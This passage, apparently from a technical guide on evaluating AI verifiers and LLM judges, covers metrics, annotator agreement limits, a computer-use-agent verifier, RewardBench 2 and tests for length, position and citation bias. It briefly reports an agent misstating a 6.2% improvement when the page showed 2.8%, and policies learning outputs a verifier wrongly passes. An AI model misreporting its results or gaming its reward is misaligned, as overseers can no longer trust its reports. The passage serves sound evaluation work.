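When only 5% of 1,000 answers are good, the verifier passes 45 of the 50 good ones and 190 of the 950 bad ones, so four out of five passed answers are bad. A team that measured 82% precision on a balanced test set could easily run into this on hard tasks, where the policy rarely succeeds. Accuracy barely changes between the rows, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

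*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares two verifiers that had similar accuracy but made different errors. GPT-6 Astra and JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning, both checked 3,000 answers from HaluEval, a dataset of correct and invented answers with supporting evidence. JEV was 87.3% accurate and GPT-6 Astra was 88.4% accurate. JEV rejected slightly more of the invented answers (80.1% against 79.6%) but passed fewer of the correct ones (94.4% against 97.1%).

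Scores call for a different measure, rank correlation, which compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For n items without ties, Spearman's version is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

If people rank five chatbots A, B, C, D, E and the verifier swaps the first two, the rank differences are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Because this measure depends only on order, it suits scoring verifiers, whose scores have no fixed zero point.

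### Which use needs which measure

A verifier used to compare systems has to rank them correctly, so the natural measure is rank correlation across systems. With only two or three systems, rank correlation means little, and the team needs to check whether the verifier makes errors at the same rates on each. Suppose 30% of system A's answers are good and 25% of system B's are. With the example verifier, A's pass rate is 41%. If B writes more persuasively and the verifier passes 30% of its bad answers instead of 20%, B's pass rate is 45%, and B ranks above A despite being worse. To detect this, the team has to calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each system.

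A team that uses the verifier to pass or reject single outputs needs to know its precision, the share of passed outputs that are good, and its sensitivity, the share of good outputs that it passes. Precision depends on how many of the outputs are good to begin with, so the team needs to calculate it for the proportion it expects in use.

Best-of-n selection and training depend on how the verifier ranks answers to the same prompt. A rank correlation over a whole dataset can be high even when this ranking is poor. If a verifier scored every answer to an easy question high and every answer to a hard one low, its scores would correlate well with people's ratings even if it ordered the answers to each question at random. Calculating the correlation within each prompt, or counting how often the verifier and people pick the same top answer, avoids this problem. False positives also matter in training,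 because the policy can learn to produce the bad outputs that the verifier passes.

The certainty of each figure depends on how many answers it is calculated from, and specificity is calculated from the bad answers alone. The tenants' chatbot team set aside 300 pairs (600 answers) for checking. If 5% of those answers are bad, specificity is calculated from only 30 answers, and a result of 0.80 is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

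### The limit that disagreement sets

A verifier can also lose points for being right when the label is wrong. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, about the rate that OpenAI reported in 2022 for the people who compared outputs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Assume that people really prefer one answer in each pair, that every annotator picks it with the same probability *a* on every pair, and that their errors are independent. Their accuracy follows from their rate of agreement, as before:

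a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73, so a = (1 + √0.46) / 2 = 0.84

A perfect verifier would therefore score 84% against single labels. The majority label from three such annotators is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.93, so the same verifier would score 93% against majority labels.

A verifier can therefore agree with single labels more than 73% of the time. At 73%, it is as good as one annotator. If it agrees 80% of the time, it must match the underlying preference about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of three people does.

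The comparison also depends on whether the labels come from one annotator or a consensus. A verifier as good as one annotator would agree with a second annotator 73% of the time, but with the majority of three others 79% of the time. Comparing a verifier's agreement with a consensus to the agreement between two individuals therefore makes the verifier look better than it is.

These figures depend on assumptions, including the false one that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and picks at random on the other 54%. Two annotators then agree on 46% + 27% = 73% of pairs, as before, but no verifier can expect to score above 73%, however many labels go into the majority. If annotators judge independently, the limit against single labels is somewhere between 73% and 84%. Three labels per pair can't narrow this range, because three annotators would be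 unanimous on 59.5% of pairs whether the pairs were equally hard or split in this way. Five annotators would be unanimous on 42% of pairs if all were equally hard, and on 49% with the split.

Annotators' errors are not always independent either. If annotators share a mistake, such as preferring the fluent answer with the wrong dose, their 73% agreement overstates how often they are right, and a verifier that has learned the same mistake can agree with them more than 84% of the time.

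The labels may also reflect more than one preference. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% on the HH-RLHF comparisons as a sign of systematic disagreement. If 84% of annotators consistently applied one standard and 16% the opposite one, two annotators picked at random would again agree 73% of the time. The "perfect" verifier would then be predicting the choices of the larger group.

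Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two judges. On a sample of 240 HaluEval answers, JEV agreed with 87.5% of the labels and GPT-6 with 86.7%. Li and colleagues then had a person recheck the answers on which either judge disagreed with the label. This person saw neither the label nor the verdicts. The evidence didn't support the label for 24 of the 26 answers on which both judges had disagreed with it. With the corrected labels, JEV's accuracy rose to 95.8% and GPT-6's to 98.3%. This check would have missed any wrong labels that both judges had agreed with.

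### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, April 2026) shows how much these choices matter in practice. It describes the Universal Verifier, which decides whether an AI agent has completed a task on the web, such as booking a table. The verifier's developer built it from prompts and code around GPT-5.2, without further training the model. Over 32 experiments in three weeks, the developer compared each version with human labels and used the results to revise it.

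The verifier begins by writing a rubric from the task alone. Early versions wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and the model tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done. The early rubrics also included requirements that nobody had requested. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed because it lost points for missing ticket information and links. Without those criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Better rubrics accounted for about half of the total improvement in kappa.

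Criteria must also be independent, so that an agent loses points only once for each mistake. One agent was asked to report the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice, but not for the later step of finding Timberlake's net worth.

The verifier gives a process score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent carried out the task, and a separate yes-or-no outcome for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that reaches the right product but is then stopped by a login wall can earn a full process score and still fail on outcome. The verifier therefore has to distinguish mistakes the agent could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong date, from obstacles it could not control, such as a sold-out item.

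The last principle concerns evidence. A long task produces dozens of screenshots, and the crucial one may appear anywhere. The verifier rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, then examines the few most relevant to each. One typical run, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, took 65 model calls. In another run, the verifier detected that an agent had reported a 6.2% improvement when the page showed 2.8%. A separate step checks for side effects, such as an item left in the shopping cart when the user had only asked about delivery times.

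To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, which contains 246 human-labelled trajectories (records of an agent's actions and screenshots) from one small agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140, and outside annotators labelled the other 106, with two people on each and a third to break ties. The table compares the verifier's results for outcomes with those of two older verifiers.

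| Verifier | Trajectories | Accuracy | Kappa | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 140 | 81% | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| WebJudge | 140 | 72% | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebVoyager | 140 | 67% | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| Universal Verifier | 106 | 88% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
| WebJudge | 106 | 64% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | 106 | 48% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |

The Universal Verifier's accuracy is higher on the 106 trajectories than on the 140, but its kappa is lower because a smaller share of the 106 succeeded. If that share is *s*, the other figures give 0.69s + 0.92(1 − s) = 0.88, so s is about 17%. Always answering "fail" would therefore have scored about 83%, only slightly below the verifier's 88%. About 58% of the 140 trajectories succeeded, so always answering "success" would have scored about 58%, well below the verifier's 81%.

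The effect of a false positive rate also depends on the proportion of failures. Among the 106, failures outnumber successes almost five to one, so passing just 8% of the failures makes about a third of all passes wrong. On the 140, about 99% of passes were right. The 106 include only about 18 successes, so the 31% figure is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

The older verifiers ran on older models, which explains part of the gap. When the researchers moved WebVoyager to GPT-5.2, its kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.43 on the 140 trajectories and from 0.13 to 0.36 on the 106. It accepted far fewer failed trajectories but rejected more successful ones. WebJudge's kappa rose less on the 106 and fell on the 140, so the Universal Verifier's design seems to matter too.

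Even the looser verifiers may be good enough for comparing agents. Fara-7B's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own verifier and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The rates for an agent based on GPT-5 were 90.6% and 71.0%. Both verifiers ranked the agents in the same order, as did the two verifiers used on each of two other benchmarks. But a company that wanted to know how often Fara-7B succeeds would get very different answers depending on the verifier.

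### Blind and informed labels

The outside annotators judged each trajectory twice. In the blind stage, they saw the task, the agent's record and the rubric without any scores. In the informed stage, they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. The 0.58 in the table is based on the informed labels.

| Outcome labels for the 106 trajectories | Blind | Informed |
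|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Failures passed | 5% | 4% |
| Successes rejected | 62% | 35% |
| Share of successes implied by these figures | 28% | 16% |

The informed kappa here is 0.63 rather than 0.58, probably because 0.58 is an average over three verifier runs. Against the blind labels, the verifier rejected most of the trajectories that people considered successful and was only about 7 points more accurate than always answering "fail".

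Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes, they compare the verifier's kappa of 0.58 with the kappa between two annotators, which was 0.57 in the blind stage and 0.53 in the informed stage. If both figures come from the blind stage, the verifier's kappa is 0.39 against the annotators' 0.57, and the conclusion fails. Even that comparison gives the verifier an advantage, because its kappa measures agreement with a consensus. The conclusion holds up better for process scores, where the verifier's blind kappa was 0.43 and the annotators' was 0.36 or 0.45, depending on how the researchers converted the annotators' judgments to yes or no.

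Low blind agreement can reflect annotators' mistakes as well as the verifier's. Annotators changed 34 outcome judgments after seeing the verifier's reasoning, and 31 of those changes were from success to a failure that the verifier had identified. Some of the changes clearly corrected mistakes. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and an annotator marked the task a success, but a cheaper car was visible in the results.

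People may also have deferred to the verifier. Of the 34 changes, 33 were towards its verdict, and a persuasive explanation might have moved annotators even where the verdict was wrong. The verifier's agreement with a careful judge is close to the informed figure if every change was a correction, but 0.39 if every change was deference. To measure deference, a team could show annotators deliberately wrong verdicts on some trajectories and count how many they accept. Alternatively, new annotators could settle the disputed cases without knowing which verdict was the verifier's.

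The informed labels also make the comparison with WebJudge and WebVoyager unfair, since annotators read only the Universal Verifier's reasons. The 140 in-house labels avoid that problem, but the developer used them to improve the verifier, so the 0.64 probably overstates how well it would do on new trajectories. Some of the differences between versions may also be due to chance, because runs with identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

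A coding agent also attempted the developer's work. Starting from blank prompts, it reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day. It made many small fixes, whereas the expert had worked out general rules, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones. When the agent started from the expert's best version, it raised kappa further, though it was optimising against the same 140 labels.

### RewardBench 2

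Few teams can afford to label enough outputs to compare dozens of verifiers, so many choose one by its score on a public benchmark. RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a harder successor to the RewardBench test used for many of the training results above. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts came from people's unpublished conversations with chatbots, so a verifier is less likely to have seen them in training.

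Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the verifier has to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a test with pairs of answers. The method for deciding which answer is correct varies across the six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agreed on whether the answer was accurate |
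| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote proposed the right answer, and the team checked every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied rubrics about when to refuse |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers responded to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The team wrote and checked questions with several right answers |

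A Ties question might ask for a colour of the rainbow. The verifier should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. This tests whether it scores some equally good answers arbitrarily higher than others. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Ties has fewer questions than Focus, so each Ties question counts almost five times as much.

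Hardly any of these labels record which answer people preferred. Malik and colleagues chose tests of correctness because preferences are subjective, so a high score doesn't show that a verifier agrees with people. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points to a correlation of just 0.03 between verifiers' scores on RewardBench 2 and on PPE Preference, a benchmark based on human preferences.

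When RewardBench 2 appeared in June 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 77.2%. Models typically scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. Precise instructions were the hardest domain, where most of the leading models scored 35–45%.

Scores have since risen considerably. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.7% for its own system and 84.1% for the best of the verifiers it was compared with, a version of Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2. The system prompts an unmodified 235-billion-parameter model to identify the differences between two answers, write a rubric about them, and compare the answers on each criterion. The researchers used about 2,000 human-labelled pairs to refine the guidelines for writing rubrics. With the original guidelines, the system scored 85.4%. With an 8-billion-parameter model it scored 75.1%, mainly because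 it got only 26.9% on precise instructions, little better than guessing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page still lists the benchmark as unsaturated.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable. *VERA* (2026) points out that the published Ties score depends on the gaps between scores, while its own judges select an answer, so averages that include Ties don't measure the same thing. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out. Li and colleagues used only 100 prompts, on which GPT-6 with little reasoning scored 75.0% and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 79.0%. Each figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way with so small a sample, so the 4-point difference doesn't show that the small verifier is better.

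An average can also hide a large drop in one domain. *VERA* describes judges trained on another model's judgments and on chatbot preferences, with no dedicated safety training. The 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on Safety fell from 81.4% to 50.4%. A team whose chatbot handles dangerous requests would benefit from checking the Safety score before the average.

Verifiers can also learn the quirks of a public test. Wang examined 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench that ask the model to repeat its answer letter five times. He removed that instruction and the repeated letters, which have no bearing on which answer is right. Four Skywork verifiers lost 4.6 to 5.9 points, but the version trained on the most data lost 13.6, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that part of its score came from familiarity with the format. The same concern applied less strongly to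 RewardBench 2 in mid-2025, when it was new, but its data has now been public for well over a year.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a verifier is. For best-of-n selection, they had an 8-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, code and factual questions. Each of 113 verifiers then selected the answers it scored highest. The average quality of the selected answers correlated with the verifiers' RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. However, all the answers came from a single policy, and the verifiers varied widely in quality. Correlations usually shrink when a team compares only the best few verifiers.

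The benchmark predicted training results much less well. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 different verifiers, using proximal policy optimisation, an older relative of the group-based method described earlier. The policy's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training and rose to about 60 with a suitable verifier, whether that verifier scored 49.8% or 68.5% on RewardBench 2. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but beyond a decent level, a higher score brought almost no gain.

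Whether the verifier and the policy had the same origins mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the verifier started from a different model than the policy or trained on a different set of prompts, even if the verifier ranked near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to follow the highest-scoring verifier's training recipe, starting from their own model, rather than download the verifier itself for this purpose.

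## Testing whether the verifier rewards length, style or position

A verifier can agree with people most of the time and still respond to features that have little to do with quality, such as an answer's length, its formatting, or whether it comes first. Such a bias is harder to detect when the annotators share it.

If the verifier for the tenants' chatbot tends to choose whichever answer comes first, its agreement with the annotators will fall, because they saw the answers in random order. The agreement figure alone won't show why it fell. But if annotators tend to pick the longer of two equally correct answers, a verifier trained on their choices will learn to do the same, and its agreement with them will rise. No agreement measure can reveal this bias, because agreement is measured against the annotators' own choices.

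Searching for disagreements between people and the verifier also misses biases they share. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, drew on 1,830 cases in which people unanimously disagreed with a model's verdict, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts when the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and 36.6% when they changed an answer's length. Such cases can reveal a preference for lists that people don't have, but would miss one that people share.

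### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual test can detect length, style and position bias. The team takes pairs that the verifier has already judged, changes one surface feature, and counts how often the verifier's preferred answer changes. To test for position bias, the team swaps the order of the two answers. To test for length or style bias, it rewrites one answer so that only that feature changes.

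Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because many models don't always give the same verdict on the same prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice and calculated

excess = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by repetition

Suppose repeating the same comparison changes 10 verdicts in 100, and the edit alone would change 20. Chance reverses about 2 of those 20 back to the original verdict and changes about 8 of the other 80. The team sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes, subtracts 10, and gets an excess of 16 instead of 20. The excess can therefore understate the effect of an inconsistent verifier's bias, but it doesn't overstate it.

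A verifier can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but the share of its verdicts favouring the first answer was 19 percentage points from an even split.

The team should also test each edit separately on the better answer and the worse one. Some models Lukassen and colleagues tested avoided answers with invented citations. Adding a citation to the worse answer raised the median model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, which looks like good judgment, but adding one to the better answer cut it to 41%.

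Rewrites can change more than the intended feature, and a model may miss the extra changes. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) found that four models' rates of falsely approving a change of meaning, such as "often" becoming "always", rose by 23 to 60 percentage points when the change was part of a broader rewrite. With a checklist, three of the models approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80. For the tenants' chatbot, a checklist could cover deadlines, amounts, conditions, and words such as "must" and "may".

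A neutral edit provides a further control. Lukassen and colleagues added notes such as "Assistant A identifies as Black" to some prompts and compared their effect with that of a note calling the assistant a software engineer. The identity notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral one, so adding any note at all seems to cause the changes.

### What current verifiers reward and punish

Lukassen and colleagues tested seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. One of the typed models is JEV, which Li and colleagues compared with GPT-6 Astra. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers being judged. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts for seven of the twelve tests.

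| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 | Eight decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |
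| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |

Across all twelve tests, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. Position bias has almost disappeared from the newer judges, but they react much more strongly to padding and invented citations on the better answer. Without those two tests, the 2026 median would fall to about 6.9, while GPT-4o's average would stay at 8.7.

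Some of these reactions may also be sound judgment. It is reasonable to distrust an invented citation, and padding can make a clear answer less clear than the alternative. A reader might well prefer the other answer to an angry rewrite that begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only human judgments of the same pairs could show how much of the effect of tone is bias.

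The decision models cost far less than the language-model judges, but all eight had a position bias. Fine-tuning can also introduce a bias. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 of every 100 verdicts from Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 of every 100 from two decision models built on it. A team that fine-tunes a judge therefore needs to test it again.

Position can matter more when the pairs are harder to judge. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers for 16 judges, a median of 9% of verdicts changed on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. But two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

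Norman and colleagues also measured length bias, but without rewriting any answers. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict, and found a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. A correlation near zero shows no overall preference for longer answers, but a judge that rewards length on some pairs and penalises it on others would get the same result. A rewriting test is still worthwhile, as the newer judges' response to padding shows.

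### Equal accuracy, unequal bias

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases, and uses it to test 11 judges that write their verdicts and 7 verifiers that output scores. For length and style, the researchers took human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference and had a language model add the feature being tested to the answer people had rejected and remove it from the one they had preferred. They kept only the rewritten pairs for which a stronger model's choice still matched the human label.

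The table shows accuracy on the original pairs. The last three columns show the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite, and the final column averages this share over all the biases that apply to each verifier.

| Verifier | Original accuracy | Length | Formatting | All biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
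| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 23.3% |

The last two are scoring verifiers, which score each answer separately and so can't have a position bias. Their accuracy on the original pairs is almost identical, but the rewrites turned the second verifier's correct verdicts into wrong ones twice as often as the first's.

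The real difference may be even larger, because rewriting can also turn a wrong verdict into a right one. For the Skywork verifier, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a net loss of 45 out of 3,004. For the other verifier, the figures were 588 and 161, a net loss of 427. These net figures probably understate the bias somewhat, because the filter kept rewritten pairs on which a strong model could still find the better answer.

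An edit can also change a score without changing the verdict. For swaps, citations, emotional tone and claimed majorities, the median decision model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points on 19–24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. A team that uses scores to train a policy should therefore measure changes in both the score and the verdict.

### Examples that make a judge lenient

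The examples in a judge's prompt can also bias its judgments. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used LLaMA-3.1-8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. They gave it four worked examples at a time and varied how many showed an accepted answer, but had it judge the same 200 answers from each of two datasets.

| Examples showing acceptance | Judge's acceptance rate, NExT-QA | Judge's acceptance rate, MSVD-QA |
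|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Examples skewed towards acceptance pushed the judge 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus, but examples skewed towards rejection did not push it below the consensus. Ahmad and colleagues think this is because the judge already leans towards acceptance. The evidence for the asymmetry is thin because it comes from one small model and one skewed set in each direction. The acceptance-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. Still, a team can easily balance its examples and average the results over several sets.

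A judge can accept answers at a realistic rate and still get many verdicts wrong. With one of the balanced sets on NExT-QA, the judge accepted 40 answers that people rejected and rejected 42 that people accepted. Its acceptance rate was within one percentage point of the consensus rate, but 41% of its verdicts were wrong.

### Removing a length effect

Position bias is simple to correct. The team runs each comparison in both orders and averages the two probabilities, so each answer appears once in each position. This doubled the compute for Lukassen and colleagues' decision models and changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

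Length is harder, because a longer answer may really be better. A common method adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(quality of A − quality of B + c × (length of A − length of B))

Here c measures how strongly the verifier prefers longer answers. After fitting the model to estimate c, the team can subtract the length effect and rank the answers by quality alone.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons alone can't determine c. Suppose answer A is one unit longer than B, and the verifier prefers it 70% of the time. As before, that means a total gap of 0.85, but many combinations produce it:

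| Quality of A minus quality of B | c | Total gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| −0.50 | 1.35 | 0.85 |

In the first row, A is better and the verifier has no length bias, while in the last, A is worse and wins because of its length. Comparing A and B with other answers doesn't help distinguish these cases. Each answer has one fixed length, so changing the quality assigned to each answer in proportion to its length can cancel any change in c. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because the same pair can appear in both orders.

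Software that fits this model still returns a value for c, but only because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated. The correction helps if that assumption is roughly true. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people tended to rate longer summaries higher. With the length correction, the method found 43% of the best summaries there, down from 52% without it.

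LLMBar gave the opposite result. It includes pairs in which the worse answer is designed to look better. On one such subset, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where it chose longer answers about as often as they were better, agreement barely changed. Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit the correction, so the result doesn't show that a team could have found the correction from the verifier's comparisons alone.

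One solution is to use the rewriting test to estimate a correction. When the verifier compares a short and a long version of the same content, the quality terms cancel, so the verdict gives c directly. This works only if the longer version adds nothing of value, which is another reason to have people judge some of the rewritten pairs.

The other way is to collect a small set of trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more labels, Xu and colleagues' rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each label count. The trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of harmful corrections on new sets could still be as high as 6%. When the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with 10 labels and 59% with 40.

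If people prefer the longer version because it is easier to follow, the team should keep the length effect. If they prefer it even though it is no clearer, the team has to decide whether the verifier should copy that preference.

### When instructions produce ties

A simpler correction is to tell the judge to ignore a feature. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested this with citations. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time. Newer judges disfavored citations in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, but those citations were invented books, web addresses and quotations, some of them implausible. Zhao and colleagues used source titles, sentence numbers and evidence snippets. A team should therefore test the kind of citation its own policy produces.

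Stricter instructions stopped judges from preferring answers with citations, but also made them miss real differences in quality. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs of answers that all reached the right conclusion. In each pair, only one answer had citations, and it skipped or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 pairs. When the prompt told the judge to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called a tie in the rest. With the strictest prompt, which required ties, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time.

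Those ties partly reflect the prompts' instructions, since both answers were correct. But a team that checked only for citation bias would count them as a success. A test on obvious errors would also have missed the problem, because the judges still chose the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost differences by splitting the task into two model calls. The first turned each answer into a record of its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations. The second compared the records. The three commercial judges then chose the complete answer 97–100% of the time, at more than five times the cost. Because the first call notes missing support, it already does part of the judging.

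### Training against surface features

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove the biases through training. They had GPT-4o write extra losing answers that contained subtle errors and strongly displayed a feature such as length or confident wording. Training then raised the score of the preferred answer relative to all the losing ones. For a scoring verifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting made 31.2% of correct verdicts wrong before this training and 9.3% after it. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.2% on the original pairs and from 60.6% to 56.6% on JudgeBench, but rose slightly on three other benchmarks.

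This training may replace one bias with its opposite. The extra answers with these features always lost, so the verifier could learn to penalize the features instead of ignoring them. That would explain why it was more accurate on the rewritten pairs (83.7%) than on the originals, but the filter may also have made the rewritten pairs easier. Adding the features to the better answers would show which explanation is right.

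### A test schedule

The team behind the tenants' chatbot could use 200 of its 300 checking pairs for the following tests.

| Version of each pair | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Original, sent twice | 400 |
| Answers swapped | 200 |
| Padding on each answer in turn | 400 |
| List formatting on each answer in turn | 400 |
| Citation on each answer in turn | 400 |
| Neutral rewording of each answer in turn | 400 |
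| Total | 2,200 |

At 26 seconds per verdict, this takes about 16 hours on one processor. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid for their 2026 judges, it would cost about $1 to $16.

1. Before running the tests, the team sets a limit for each excess. Lukassen and colleagues called an effect a bias only if its whole margin of error lay above 5 verdicts per 100. With 200 pairs, an excess of 10 is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so a borderline result calls for more pairs.
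2. A person checks a sample of the rewrites against the list of deadlines, amounts and conditions.
3. The team calculates the excess separately for edits to the better and the worse answer, and compares it with the excess for neutral rewording.
4. Three annotators compare the original and padded versions of 50 answers, without knowing which is which. At three minutes per comparison, this takes 7.5 hours. The team corrects for length only if they don't value the padding.
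5. After any correction, the team checks that the verifier still detects moderate differences in quality and hasn't started calling them ties.

If the verifier passes or rejects single answers, the team leaves out the swap and includes plenty of answers near the pass mark, because close verdicts are the easiest to change. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, edits reversed 30% of the verdicts that decision models gave with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90% confidence. The team repeats the schedule whenever it changes the verifier's model, prompt or examples.

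## When the human judgment is the weaker one

Most of the tests described so far rely on people to say which output is better. That is a problem when people can't easily tell a good output from a convincing bad one, as with long proofs or summaries of documents that annotators have no time to read. A verifier may judge these outputs better than the annotators do, and comparing it with their labels will then make it look worse than it is.

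### Why agreement stops measuring quality

Suppose an annotator and a verifier both judge whether each of 100 answers is correct, and an expert later determines which ones are correct. The annotator is right about 80 answers and the verifier about 90, and their errors are independent.

| | Annotator right | Annotator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier right | 72 | 18 |
| Verifier wrong | 8 | 2 |

Suppose an annotator and a verifier each mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect. The annotator is wrong about 20 and the verifier about 10, including 2 that the annotator also gets wrong. They agree on 74 answers, the 72 they both get right and the 2 they both get wrong. A second verifier makes the same 8 mistakes where the annotator is right, but repeats 17 of the annotator's 20 mistakes. It agrees with the annotator on 72 + 17 = 89 answers, so a team that chose by agreement would pick it, even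 though it is right about only 75 answers and the first verifier is right about 90.

The whole difference comes from 15 answers that the annotator got wrong. The worse verifier made the same errors, which gave it 15 points of agreement that the better verifier lost by judging those answers correctly. Without the expert, the team sees only how often the verifier and annotator agree, so it can't tell the 18 answers where the verifier was right from the 8 where the annotator was. Rechecking the disputed answers would separate those, but to find the shared errors, the team also has to recheck a sample of the answers on which everyone agreed.

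### Outputs that learn to convince

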